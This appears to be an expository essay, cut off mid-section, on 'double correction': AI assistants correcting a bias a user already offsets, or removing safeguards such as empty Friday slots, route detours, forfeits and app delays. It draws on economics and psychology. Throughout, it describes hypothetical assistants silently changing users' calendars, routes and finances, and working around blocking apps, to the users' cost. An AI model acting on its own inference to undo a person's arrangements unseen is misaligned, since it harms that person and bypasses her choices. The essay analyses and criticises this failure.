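# Double correction: when an AI corrects a bias that a person is already compensating for

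## What double correction is and where the idea comes from

Double correction happens when someone already compensates for a bias and then receives outside help that goes wrong because it corrects the same bias without accounting for what she does. The idea comes from economists' arguments about taxes and savings plans. It matters for AI assistants because they schedule, recommend and remove small obstacles for people who may have put some of those obstacles there on purpose. Few studies test this failure directly with AI assistants, so much of the case rests on research about people and policy, and on inference from it.

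Suppose a freelance translator has noticed that her jobs run longer than she expects, so she adds half to every estimate before writing it down. Her new scheduling assistant has learned, correctly, that people underestimate how long tasks take, and it also adds half to whatever she enters. When she guesses that a job will take ten hours, she enters fifteen, and the assistant schedules twenty-two and a half. As a result, she turns away work she had time for.

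Her *raw bias* is the systematic error her estimates would have if she did nothing about it. The half she adds is her *compensation*, which means anything a person does, on purpose or by habit, to offset a raw bias or a known flaw in a tool. The *residual bias* is what remains after subtracting the compensation from the raw bias. If her rule of thumb is good, her residual bias is close to zero and she needs no help with estimates. But the assistant corrects for her raw bias, so the total correction is larger than the bias and the result lands on the other side of the target, which is called *overshoot*. The assistant's mistake is treating the number she typed as an unadjusted guess, though its general premise may be sound.

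The failure has a second form, in which the assistant removes a person's compensation instead of adding a correction. Suppose that the translator also keeps her Friday afternoons empty because something always runs over. This is a *safeguard*: a compensation in the form of a rule, obstacle, delay or cost that a person has imposed on herself. It looks exactly like idle time in the calendar, so an assistant that fills gaps will offer the slot to a client, leaving her no spare time when the next job runs over. This brings back the part of her raw bias that the free afternoon used to absorb, rather than causing an overshoot. Other safeguards are just as easy to mistake for waste, such as a detour to avoid the street with the donut shop, which looks like bad navigation.

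The name suits the first form better, since in the second the assistant removes a correction. One name for both is still useful because both happen when the assistant doesn't know what the person was already doing. An assistant could also make both errors at once, by padding the translator's estimates while filling her Fridays. The errors would then partly cancel, and either would be hard to spot from the outside.

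### Rizzo and Whitman's argument

The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009) gave an early, and perhaps the first, full statement of the problem in a law review article, *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*. They criticised policies that use behavioural economics to help people do better by their own standards, such as taxes on fatty food, automatic enrolment in savings plans and cooling-off periods for purchases. They set aside most of the philosophical objections and asked whether policymakers could know enough to carry out such policies well. The title alludes to Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, which was that the knowledge an economy needs exists only scattered among many people. Rizzo and Whitman listed six kinds of knowledge that a policymaker would need about the people she wants to help, including what those people already do about their biases, which the article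 calls self-debiasing or self-regulation.

Their worked example is *present bias*, the tendency to give immediate rewards and costs more weight than one's own longer-term view supports. They suppose that a policymaker has somehow learned how a man would weigh the present against the future if he followed his true preferences, and how far his impatience departs from that when nothing restrains it. This departure is his unmodified bias, which is the same as raw bias. The policymaker still cannot set the right tax on, say, potato chips, because the man may ration his treats or refuse to keep any in the house. The tax has to correct only the impatience that remains despite these measures. This is his effective bias, or residual bias, and it differs from his unmodified bias if his self-regulation works at all.

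Much of the evidence on biases comes from laboratory experiments, and Rizzo and Whitman think that measuring a bias without people's self-debiasing overstates its effect in their lives. Self-debiasing depends on circumstances that laboratories remove. A man who saves by automatic deduction from each paycheck but lets himself spend windfalls may look careless in an experiment that hands him money, because the experiment doesn't measure his regular saving. The same problem would presumably affect a scheduling assistant that takes its figure for underestimation from studies of unadjusted guesses. If the assistant had compared the translator's own entries with her finishing times, it would have found little to correct.

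The article sorts the methods that people use into three kinds. Cognitive methods happen in the head. For example, someone prone to rash decisions resolves to count slowly to ten before acting, or someone sets a mental budget for entertainment and sticks to it. (A budget can also permit indulgence, as when someone who overworks commits to taking a holiday.) Environmental methods change the surroundings. A smoker tells his family that he is quitting so that they will disapprove if he lapses, and a gambler leaves his bank cards at home. Directly behavioural methods are rewards and punishments that people give themselves, such as a trip to the cinema for meeting a weight-loss goal.

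These kinds of method plausibly correspond to the two ways an assistant can fail, though Rizzo and Whitman had no reason to make that connection. An environmental method often leaves something that software can act on, such as a standing transfer or a longer route home, so an assistant might remove it. A cognitive method may leave only its result, such as the translator's enlarged figure, so an assistant is more likely to make the mistake of adding a second correction.

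They conclude from the existence of self-debiasing that a policy that ignores it can move a person "even farther away from his optimal decision" than he would be without the policy. That baseline includes what he already does to control himself, such as rationing or keeping his cupboards empty, so even a moderate policy can leave him worse off if he has already corrected most of his bias. They do not claim that self-regulation removes all biases, or even most of them. People may not know their own biases, their methods may fail, and some people overcorrect, as tightwads do. In practice, the argument implies that some policies are unnecessary and others should be softened, with lower taxes or shorter cooling-off periods. The claim that a policy can backfire in this way is a deduction, and they give no example in that passage of an actual tax or default that did so.

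The same article makes a related argument about biases that offset each other. Impatience makes a person put too little effort into a project whose benefits come later, overconfidence makes her put in too much, and together they may leave her near the right amount. If someone corrects only her overconfidence, she does worse. As in double correction, fixing one bias upsets a balance, but here the person did nothing to create that balance, so she has no workaround that an assistant could notice or that she could report if asked.

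### From taxes to AI assistants

Rizzo and Whitman wrote about taxes and defaults. Applying their argument to an AI assistant is an inference, though some of the differences between an assistant and those policies strengthen the argument.

A uniform tax is too high for some people and too low for others, but its defenders can at least argue that the gains outweigh the losses. That argument doesn't help the translator, because an assistant corrects one person at a time. The same extra time might help a colleague who never allows for delays, but the translator already allows for them, so the whole error ends up in her own schedule. The correction also looks to her like personal advice.

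Some evidence suggests that general corrections have more effect on people who need them less. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024), one of the paternalists whom Rizzo and Whitman criticise, reports that calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can show the same pattern. Rizzo and Whitman cite a similar finding that moderate drinkers respond more to alcohol prices than heavy drinkers do. These comparisons divide people by how much trouble they have or how much they consume, not by whether they already compensate, so they do not measure double correction. But they make it plausible that the people who heed a correction are often those who need it least, and someone conscientious enough to pad her own estimates could easily be one of them.

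Assistants also act often and in many parts of a person's life. A tax on fatty food interacts with her self-restraint only when she buys food. An assistant that handles her calendar, savings and route home may encounter a different workaround in each, several times a day, and she may compensate well in one area and not at all in another.

Visibility matters too, because a person who can see the second correction can withdraw her own. A tax on potato chips, for example, is visible in the price. The translator will probably object if the assistant shows her fifteen hours next to its larger figure, but if it writes the larger figure into the calendar without telling her, both corrections stay. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that nudging, or steering people's choices without forbidding any, could become invisible and pervasive once large AI systems do it. The paper is warning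 about where the technology could go, and it doesn't estimate how often assistants act unseen today.

The argument is weaker for an assistant, mainly because an assistant can observe its user and ask her questions. Rizzo and Whitman wrote that the ideal tax would match each individual's degree of impatience, but they dismissed it as impractical, which it is for a tax office. Sunstein's proposal, by contrast, relies on personal information. People tell what he calls a choice engine something about themselves and their preferences, and then receive a recommendation, which AI can tailor to them. No legislature could ask every buyer of potato chips what he already does about his appetite, but a scheduling assistant can ask the translator whether her figure includes a margin, and that one answer would settle her case.

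Other cases are harder because some self-correction is unconscious, as Rizzo and Whitman point out, and much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. Watching people can also mislead. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2021), a later reply to Sunstein, describes a woman whose diet allows desserts at weekends. An observer may conclude that she keeps breaking her plan when she is following it. *The Nudge Wars*, an article in *The Review of Austrian Economics*, argues more broadly that prediction from large amounts of data does not solve the paternalist's knowledge problem. An assistant is still better placed than a legislature, but how much better probably depends on whether the person could describe the compensation if asked.

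### The difference from risk compensation

Double correction is easy to confuse with *risk compensation*, in which the protection comes first and people then take less care because of it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seat belts encourage reckless driving. He estimated that the first American car safety rules, of 1966, caused more accidents but less harmful ones, with no net change in driver deaths. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls that work primitive and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He also says his critics accept that people respond in this way but dispute how much.

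A more recent study suggests that the response can be real but small. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had experimenters ask pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a surgical mask and sometimes not. The experimenter started one metre away and stood still while the pedestrian was free to move. Across more than 4,500 encounters, people stood one to four centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants, masks reduced the distance by 12 to 18 per cent. Aranguren and colleagues then modelled contagion using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a mask only halves the risk and brings people fifteen centimetres closer, and still found a net benefit from the mask.

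Risk compensation and double correction differ in the order of events. Parisians moved closer in response to the mask, whereas the translator was padding her estimates long before the assistant arrived, and the assistant can do harm even if she doesn't change her behaviour. A designer worried about double correction therefore has to find out how people already compensate, rather than predict how they will react, as with risk compensation. Rizzo and Whitman make the same distinction, listing what people do about their own biases separately from what they do to counteract a policy, such as eating more of something else when they cut down on sugary drinks.

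Reacting to the new correction may even help in the translator's case. If she stops adding her half once the assistant adds its own, the total is right again. She would be relaxing one precaution because another had appeared, which is the problem in the street and road cases. But she can only do this if she notices what the assistant is adding.

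## When a second correction helps and when it harms

An extra correction can help even a person who already compensates, as long as it is small enough. A little algebra gives the limit. Let *b* be the raw bias, *c* the person's own compensation and *a* the assistant's correction, all in the same unit, such as hours. Treat *b* as positive, and treat *c* and *a* as positive when they push against it. The error at the end is

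*b* − *c* − *a*

where zero is on target and a negative number is an overshoot.

Without the assistant, the error is the residual bias, *r* = *b* − *c*. The assistant's correction, *a*, changes the error to *r* − *a*. This makes the error larger if (*r* − *a*)² > *r*², which simplifies to *a*² > 2*ar*. For positive *a*, dividing by *a* gives *a* > 2*r*. So a correction in the right direction does harm exactly when it is more than twice the residual bias.

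A second correction equal to the bias that remains after the person's own adjustment removes the error, and one twice that size leaves an equally large error in the opposite direction. If the person has no remaining bias, or has already overcorrected, any further correction in the same direction does harm.

Suppose the assistant corrects for the full raw bias, so that *a* = *b*. The condition for harm becomes *b* > 2(*b* − *c*), or *c* > *b*/2. A full correction therefore harms anyone who already removes more than half of the bias. For example, someone who removes six hours of a ten-hour bias is four hours off alone, but six hours off in the other direction with the assistant's help.

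A factor of two is also a small margin because most biases are hard to measure accurately. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin modeled taxes on unhealthy food. Rizzo and Whitman pointed out that mistaking one candidate value of present bias for another in that model would produce a tax about twelve times too large, even before accounting for people's self-restraint.

### Two estimates, corrected twice

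If the job that the translator first estimates at ten hours really takes fifteen, then *b* is five. She adds five hours (*c*), and the assistant adds another 7.5 (*a*). Her schedule ends up 7.5 hours too long, while her unpadded guess would have been only five hours too short. The overshoot is larger than the original bias because the assistant adds a percentage to a number she has already enlarged. If it had added a flat five hours, the schedule would have been twenty hours.

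Padding by a percentage also changes the point at which the assistant's correction starts to do harm. If she pads by a fifth, she enters twelve hours, which is three short. The assistant raises this to eighteen, which is three over, so she is no better or worse off. If she pads by more than a fifth, the assistant does harm, even though a fifth removes only two of the five hours of her bias, or 40 per cent. The rule about twice the residual still holds, since the assistant adds six hours to correct a residual of three. The shortcut about removing half the bias fails because it assumes that *a* equals *b*, which isn't true here.

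Corrections to probabilities work differently. Suppose a shop's buyer feels 90 per cent sure that a supplier will deliver on time, but deliveries she feels that sure about arrive on time only 75 per cent of the time. Adding and subtracting probabilities is awkward because they cannot go above 100 per cent, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. A probability of 90 per cent is odds of nine to one, and its log-odds is the logarithm of nine. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives three to one, or 75 per cent. If the buyer has learned to make this correction, or something like it, she states the right figure.

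Her assistant halves the log-odds again, because people who feel this sure are usually overconfident. This changes her odds from three to one to about 1.73 to one (the square root of three), a probability of about 63 per cent. Her own estimate was right, and the new one is about twelve points too low. It is still slightly closer than her gut feeling, which was fifteen points too high, because each halving takes off less than the one before. For the same reason, the assistant is safer here for people who compensate only partly. On the log-odds scale, it does harm once a person has removed more than two-thirds of the bias, which in this example means an estimate below about 81 per cent.

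Some people start out underconfident, and even the first halving makes their error larger. Collins (2018), in *Opposing biases*, quotes a warning about this from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts' forecasts. Tetlock grants that overconfidence and clinging to one's beliefs may be the more common errors, but thinks that attending only to these invites over-correction. Some of his more open-minded experts took so many scenarios seriously that their probabilities for a complete set of possible futures added up to well over one.

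### One correction for many people

An assistant's maker must often choose a single correction for all users. Suppose everyone has a raw bias of ten, and half of them compensate fully while the other half do nothing. A common score is the mean squared error, the average of everyone's squared errors, which makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

| Correction | Error of those who compensate | Error of those who don't | Mean squared error |
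|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Full (10) | −10 | 0 | 50 |
| Half (5) | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fitted to each person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full correction does not reduce the overall error, because it only moves the error from one half of the users to the other. For a uniform correction *a*, the mean squared error equals the variance of people's residuals plus the square of (average residual − *a*). The rule about twice the residual therefore applies to the average residual. A uniform correction reduces the mean squared error only if it is smaller than twice the average residual, and the best uniform correction equals the average residual. Here the average residual is five, so a correction of five is best and a correction of ten leaves the mean squared error unchanged. If 60 per cent of users compensated, the full correction would raise the mean squared error from 40 to 60.

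The best uniform correction still leaves the variance, which is 25 in this example. Only fitting the correction to each person can remove it. An assistant's maker can find the average residual fairly easily by comparing what users enter with what happens, but that comparison alone doesn't show which users already compensate for the bias.

The case for the half correction is also weaker than the table suggests. It gives people who were right an error of five, and it looks good only because squaring treats one error of ten as worse than two errors of five. If harm is proportional to error, the average error is five with no correction, a half correction, a full correction or anything in between, so no uniform correction helps. Rizzo and Whitman make the general point about taxes that whether the gains exceed the losses depends on how bias is distributed among the people affected.

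The same arithmetic applies to one person on different occasions. Rizzo and Whitman argue that people are more impatient the closer a choice is to the moment of eating, so a well-fitted tax on fatty food would be higher in a restaurant than in a grocery store. For wedding food ordered a year ahead, the tax might have to become a subsidy. Any single rate is therefore too low for some of a person's purchases and too high for others.

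### Where the arithmetic stops working

The model assumes that errors add up, that there is a known target, and that the person's compensation stays fixed when the assistant arrives.

Biases and corrections can often be added together if they are measured on the right scale. Percentages of padding add up in logarithms of hours, and changes in confidence add up better in log-odds. But some biases need different kinds of correction, so knowing their total size isn't enough, whatever the scale. Rizzo and Whitman take an example from the economists Fang and Silverman, about a single mother on welfare who is too impatient to wait for the rewards of a job and doesn't foresee that she would get used to working. Both biases keep her out of work. A strict time limit on benefits may overcome her impatience, while gradual training and exposure to workplaces may help with her lack of foresight. Relying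 too much on the time limit could push her off welfare before she is ready, and relying too much on the gradual approach could keep her on it for too long.

The translator's target is the number of hours the job actually takes, so she can find out afterwards how far off she was. A single delivery, whether on time or late, can't show that 75 per cent was the right figure; that takes many such forecasts. The right number of potato chips depends on what a person really wants.

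Even when the target is known, missing it in one direction may be worse than missing it in the other. If an hour too many is only a third as bad for the translator as an hour too few, because a missed deadline loses her a client, the correction can reach four times the residual before it does harm. If an hour too many is three times as bad, the limit is one and a third times the residual.

The assumption that compensation stays fixed is probably the weakest, because people may compensate less or more once the AI starts correcting the bias. If they do, the rule should use their new level of compensation rather than the original one.

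### Biases that cancel by accident

So far *c* has been something the person does, but the arithmetic is the same if *c* is another bias that pushes the other way. Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, developed an economic model of that case. He gives the example of a friend who keeps overrating himself in exams and business ventures, and argues that teaching him some modesty could leave him worse off if he has other biases too. The argument comes from the theory of second best (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956), which holds that when several conditions for the best outcome fail at once, fixing only some of them may not improve the outcome.

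Rizzo and Whitman take their example of impatience and overconfidence offsetting each other from Besharov's model, which also includes a third bias, regret. The person feels regret if he does too little, and this increases his effort, as overconfidence does.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the project deserves forty hours. Impatience takes away twelve, overconfidence adds eight and the prospect of regret adds four, so he works forty. If an assistant corrects only his overconfidence, he works thirty-two hours. If it also removes the effect of regret, he works twenty-eight. He returns to forty only when it corrects his impatience too. An assistant that didn't know about his impatience would therefore correct every bias it knew of and leave him twelve hours short. Besharov concludes that correcting all the known biases has ambiguous effects if others remain unknown. *The Epistemology of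 Second Best*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, makes a similar claim about knowledge in general, arguing that more of it will not necessarily improve decisions, even if it takes no money or effort to acquire.

Rizzo and Whitman use Besharov's model to show how much a helper would need to know. Impatience, overconfidence and regret are measured in different units, so even someone who had measured all three could not convert them into hours without knowing how much the person values the goal and how burdensome he finds the effort. Nobody has the figures of twelve, eight and four that the example uses.

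The right target for a correction is also uncertain. Besharov takes it to be the effort of a person without any of the biases, and he admits that this is easier to defend for some biases than for others. An overconfident person is wrong about what his effort will achieve. With impatience, it is somewhat arbitrary to say that a person's preferences at one time represent his interests better than his preferences at another. Besharov thinks that ignoring the pain of regret is even more questionable.

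Besharov mentions a suggestion by Rabin that people who tend to save too little may also overestimate what they will need in retirement, so the two biases may offset each other. Rizzo and Whitman add that a smoker who discounts the future too heavily may still smoke less than he would really want to if he overestimates the health risks. Both examples are possibilities, not measurements of how often biases cancel in practice. Collins raises the good objection that anyone with a pair of opposing biases to hand can explain almost any decision afterwards. They can blame a failed gamble on overconfidence and explain a refusal to gamble by loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. The same objection applies to defending a bias by supposing that another one offsets it. Besharov's argument is a good reason not to assume that a correction helps, but it doesn't show that any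 particular correction harms.

There is more reason to expect an accurate result when a person compensates deliberately than when two biases happen to offset each other. The translator chose to add half because her jobs ran over, and if they began to finish early she could add less. Nothing similar adjusts a person's overconfidence to match his impatience, so the two might cancel on one project and not on the next. Besharov suggests that weeding out bad decisions might partly make up for this, since the decisions that survive may be good even though biased people made them. For example, a freelancer who has stayed in business for twenty years may have arrived at a workable mixture of errors without thinking about it. But her staying in business is weaker evidence that her errors cancel than a rule she can describe and check against her records.

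### Taxing a harm that the parties have already settled

In the 1960s, economists debated a problem similar to double correction when they argued about pollution. A. C. Pigou had proposed taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to others. The economics blog Knowledge Problem gives the example of a paper mill whose waste burdens a water treatment plant on the same river. Ronald Coase replied that if the two could bargain freely and their rights were clear, they would reach the best level of waste without a tax. In *Externality* (1962), Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that adding a tax to such a bargain creates a new distortion. In *On Divergences between Social Cost and Private Cost* (1962), Turvey agreed that a tax equal to the harm was too simple a solution.

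Suppose the mill gains about $100 from its first tonne of waste and a dollar less from each further tonne, so that it would dump 100 tonnes if unchecked. The plant loses about a dollar from the first tonne and a dollar more from each one after that. The best level is 50 tonnes, because any further tonne would cost the plant more than it earns the mill, and the plant pays the mill to stop there. Now the government adds a tax of $50 a tonne, which would have been the right amount if the two had not made a bargain. After tax, the mill earns nothing from its fiftieth tonne, but the plant still loses $50 from it, so the plant can cheaply pay the mill to cut further. They settle at 25 tonnes, where the mill's gain after tax and the plant's loss are both $25. That is 25 tonnes below the best level, and even if the tax revenue is put to good use, the tax has undone a quarter of the original bargain's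 benefit.

The overshoot happens because the plant receives none of the tax and every tonne still harms it, so it has as much reason to bargain as before. Similarly, if the translator's assistant pads her estimates without telling her, she still has reason to pad them herself because she doesn't know it has already done so.

Buchanan and Stubblebine also argued that some harm to others can remain even when nobody could improve matters, so finding such harm does not by itself justify intervening. Besharov similarly argues that finding a bias is not enough reason to correct it.

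Defenders of Pigou's taxes mostly accepted the point but said it applied only to small groups. MacKenzie and Ohndorf (2015), in *Coasean Bargaining in the Presence of Pigouvian Taxation*, quote William Baumol's 1972 concession that when few parties are involved, such a tax "may be too much of a good thing". Thousands of people breathing a factory's smoke are unlikely to have struck a bargain with its owner, so a tax on the smoke is unlikely to correct the same harm twice. The equivalent defence for an assistant is that a full correction is reasonable when hardly any of its users already compensate for the bias.

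MacKenzie and Ohndorf then argue that the tax can be worth having even where the parties do bargain. In their model, the mill and the plant first have to spend money on lawsuits or lobbying to settle who holds the rights. A tax makes the rights less valuable, so both sides spend less fighting over them, and the saving can outweigh the damage from cutting waste too far. This suggests that compensating itself takes time or money, which the error model omits. If the translator spends an hour a week worrying over her margins, an assistant that took over the job might leave her better off even if its figures were slightly worse than hers. But she saves the hour only if she knows the assistant has taken over and stops doing the job herself.

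### Setting one bias against another

Some interventions deliberately use one bias to offset another. Benscheidt and Carpenter (2020), in *Advanced counter-biasing*, distinguish *de-biasing*, telling people about their biases, from *counter-biasing*, using a nudge to activate a bias that improves the choice. They report that present bias can counteract choking, the tendency to perform worse when a lot of money is at stake. Presumably, delaying the reward makes it feel smaller, which reduces the pressure.

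Like any other correction, counter-biasing can be too strong or too weak. Rizzo and Whitman discuss proposals to put frightening stories on risky products to offset buyers' optimism. The stories work through availability bias, which makes people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. A more optimistic buyer needs more frightening stories, while a buyer more easily swayed by stories needs milder ones, so whoever writes them has to know how strong both biases are.

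People can also do this to themselves. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* uses the term *Bias-Self-Management* for a strategy seen in an experiment on pay. Workers could choose among contracts that presented their pay as something to gain or as something to lose. They used the loss-framed contracts to make their future selves work harder, but avoided ones they expected to fail. They were compensating deliberately, but they did it with a real bias, their own loss aversion.

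A well-meaning assistant could easily undo such an arrangement. It might correctly tell one of these workers that losing a bonus is no worse than failing to earn one of the same size. If she took this to heart, she would be free of one bias, but nothing would be left to restrain whatever had made her want the contract.

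## When the friction an assistant removes was a safeguard

Like the workers who chose loss-framed contracts, many people expect to lapse later and take precautions in advance. They walk home the long way, block a website or promise to give up a sum of money if they quit. An assistant that has a record of the friction but not the reason for it may remove the safeguard, and the lapse then returns. In the earlier notation, the assistant has reduced *c* instead of adding *a*, so the error rises back towards *b*.

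### Why people slow themselves down

Many safeguards are a response to present bias. A common model of this bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of anything *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. If *k* is one and a step is a day, something good counts for half as much if it comes tomorrow instead of now, and a third as much if it comes in two days. An extra day's wait therefore matters a lot when the reward is available now and hardly at all when it is a month away.

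This can make people change their minds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With *k* at one, the two sums are worth 100 and 55 to him today, but about 3.2 and 3.4 from a month away. When the thirtieth day arrives, he takes the $100 after all. (Dollars are a simplification, because present bias concerns when people enjoy or suffer something, and he can spend today's money next month.)

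Discounting alone doesn't cause the reversal. If value shrank by the same proportion with each day of delay (*exponential discounting*), he would stick to his choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates an old result that only exponential discounting guarantees that preferences never reverse as time passes.

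How a person handles her reversals depends on whether she expects them. A *naive agent* plans on the assumption that she will still want tomorrow what she wants today. A *sophisticated agent* predicts her later choices correctly and plans around them, but she has no more willpower than the naive agent once a temptation is in front of her. People can also be partly naive, foreseeing only some of their lapses or underestimating how strong a temptation will be.

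### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch on a small street grid. Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated, and both would rather eat at the vegetarian café than at either of two donut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a donut shop, and stops to eat there instead. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

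Suppose, for example, that lunch at the café is worth 20, a donut is worth 10 and *k* is 1. The café is eight steps away by the short route, which passes a donut shop at the sixth step, and ten steps away by the long route. At the start, Alice values the café at 20/9, or about 2.2, and the donut at 10/7, or about 1.4, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth its full 10, while the café, still two steps away, is worth only 20/3, or about 6.7, so she goes in for the donut.

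Beth foresees this, so for her the short route leads to a donut and is worth 1.4. The long route gets her to the café and is worth 20/11, or about 1.8. It also narrowly beats the other donut shop, which is five steps away and worth about 1.7. (The model in the paper is richer. Each restaurant has one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be more attractive in the moment than it is overall.)

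Suppose Beth has a navigation assistant, which calculates that she is walking ten steps to the café when eight would do. If it shows her the short route on a map, she will probably recognise the street and decline, which takes her a moment. But if she is following spoken directions without paying much attention, she will reach the donut shop at the sixth step, feel what Alice felt and go in. She will then get a lunch worth 10 instead of 20 because she followed a route meant to save her two steps.

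The assistant was right about where Beth wanted to go, but it compared the routes as if she would finish either one, when she would finish only the long one. Alice is the one who could use advice about routes, since the detour would get her to the café. She would probably reject that advice, though, because she expects to walk past the shop and sees the detour as only two extra steps.

Beth's choice changes again if the long route is closed and she knows it. Evans and colleagues note that she might then go straight to the nearer donut shop or, if she values the café enough, head for it, correctly predicting that she can resist the donuts on the way. With the numbers above, the café would have to be worth more than 30 for her to walk past the donuts. At 20, she goes straight to the nearer shop. So a person who knows her safeguard is gone may abandon the goal it protected, and an assistant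 that looked only at her new route would conclude that she likes donuts.

### A gym membership with a forfeit

Skalse and Abate use a simpler example, about a gym. Buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16 and enjoying the benefits is worth 30. These come one step after another, and the weight on each is 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the number of steps away. From home, the whole plan is worth

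−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

so joining and exercising looks better than staying at home, which is worth zero. Once she has paid and is standing at the gym door, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so going in is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and she would rather go home.

A naive person therefore buys the membership and then skips the exercise. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, so she saves the fee but misses the exercise she would have chosen from home. Skalse and Abate describe a third type, the *resolute* agent, who sticks to the preferences she had at the start and is the only one of the three who exercises.

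Their example contains no safeguard, but one is easy to add. Suppose that before joining, the sophisticated person arranges to forfeit 2 if she skips the exercise, perhaps by leaving money with a friend. At the gym door, exercising is still worth −1, but going home is now worth −2, so she exercises. Because she can predict this from home, she joins. The forfeit is a *commitment device*, a safeguard that makes a tempting future choice impossible or penalizes it.

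The penalty works so well that she never pays it. But to an assistant reviewing her finances, it looks like a clause that could cost her money and has never earned her any. If the assistant cancels it, the outcome depends on when she finds out.

| The forfeit | What she does | Value from home | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Joins and exercises | +1 | +13 |
| Cancelled, and she knows before joining | Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
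| Cancelled, and she finds out at the gym | Joins, then goes home | −1 | −1 |

If the assistant tells her in time, she loses the benefit of the plan. If she finds out only at the gym door, she has also paid for a membership she won't use, which is the naive person's mistake, even though she planned against it. If she never finds out, she exercises anyway because she still believes in the forfeit. But people are probably most likely to check whether a penalty still applies when they are looking for a way out of it.

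The size of her loss depends on whether her discounting is counted. She values the plan at 1 when she is at home, but it is worth 13 without any discounting. Besharov's doubt about whether a person's preferences at one time represent her interests better than her preferences at another applies here too. Still, both measures favour keeping the forfeit, and she would disagree only at the gym door.

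The forfeit also has a threshold, unlike the padding in the translator's estimates, where each hour added or removed changes the result a little. Any forfeit above 1 gets her to exercise, and any below 1 does not. An assistant could negotiate it down from 2 to 1.5 without changing what she does. It might then conclude that the rest is also unnecessary, but cutting the forfeit to 0.9 would have the same effect as cancelling it.

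Only someone who expects to lapse would set up the forfeit, since a naive person assumes that she will exercise without it. The people whose commitment devices an assistant can remove therefore already understand something about their own weakness, though they need not be the ones with the greatest weakness. In two home grocery delivery programmes, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found that about half of the participants accepted an offer to bind themselves to choices they had made in advance, and that those who changed their minds more were less likely to accept.

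### When the assistant adds an option

An assistant can also upset someone's plans by giving her a new opportunity. Freeman (2016) models a person who has to complete a task and can choose when. He shows that an extra opportunity to do the task can lead a naive person to finish later and a sophisticated person to finish earlier, even if neither uses it.

Suppose the translator has a tax return to do, and she is always willing to put it off by two days but not by four. If she is free only on Monday and Friday, she does it on Monday. Now suppose her assistant moves a meeting so that she is also free on Wednesday. If she is naive, she decides on Monday to do it on Wednesday, and on Wednesday she decides to do it on Friday. The free Wednesday has delayed the tax return by four days. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would put it off again on Wednesday, so she does it on Monday, as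 before.

With a different calendar, the extra slot helps. If the sophisticated translator is free on Monday and Wednesday, she leaves the tax return until Wednesday, because she knows she will have to do it then. If the assistant also frees up Friday, she realises that on Wednesday she would put it off again until Friday. A four-day delay is too long for her, so she does it on Monday.

This complicates the case against removing friction. Making things easier can prompt a sophisticated person to act sooner, because she can no longer rely on a constraint to make her act later. But an assistant would need to know a lot about her to predict which of these effects it would cause.

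### Safeguards that look like clutter or delay

Many everyday safeguards are less deliberate than forfeits and detours, and some protect against forgetting rather than temptation. For example, Malone (1983), in *How do people organize their desks?*, argued that people arrange their desks to remind themselves of things to do as well as to find things. A pile of paper in the middle of a desk may therefore be a useful reminder even if it is a bad way to file.

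Email works similarly. Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, interviewed 20 office workers at the software company Lotus and analysed the mailboxes of 18 of them. The average inbox held 2,482 items, far more than the 858 that people had filed. People left messages in the inbox, instead of deleting or filing them, when they still had to act on them, read them properly or wait for a reply, so that seeing the messages again would remind them. One user described relying on "tripping over" them.

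Five of the users had tried moving unfinished tasks into a to-do folder. Four gave up because they had to remember to open the folder, whereas they saw the inbox whenever they checked for new mail. The fifth had rearranged her screen so that the folder appeared just above her first unread message. An assistant that moved every task into a folder would therefore be using a method that most of them had abandoned, even if it never misfiled a message.

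Some people rely on clutter that others don't need. *Cognitive abilities, interfaces and tasks* reports a field study in which some users moved messages about pending tasks into other applications, such as a calendar, while others kept them in the inbox as reminders. Clearing the inbox could make the second group miss something but would do little harm to the first. It is also hard to sort people into types by looking at their mailboxes. Whittaker and Sidner had divided their users into those who filed often, occasionally or never. *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later* examined 600 mailboxes at a technology company and found little evidence of such distinct strategies, with most users somewhere in the middle.

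Psychologists call it *self-nudging* when people arrange their own surroundings to make a better choice more likely. *Self-nudging toward physical activity* (2026) gives the example of keeping dumbbells in the office as a reminder to exercise, though they take up space and look out of place. *Citizens Versus the Internet* lists digital versions, including apps that limit time on the phone, schedule emails or block notifications for a while. Each of these apps slows a person's replies, so an assistant that tries to speed them up has a reason to get around the app.

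### A pause before Instagram

The best measurements of a self-imposed delay come from an app called one sec, which Frederik Riedel told TIME he built to deal with his own social media habit. When a user tries to open an app she has chosen to target, one sec makes her wait a few seconds, shows her a message and then has her choose whether to continue.

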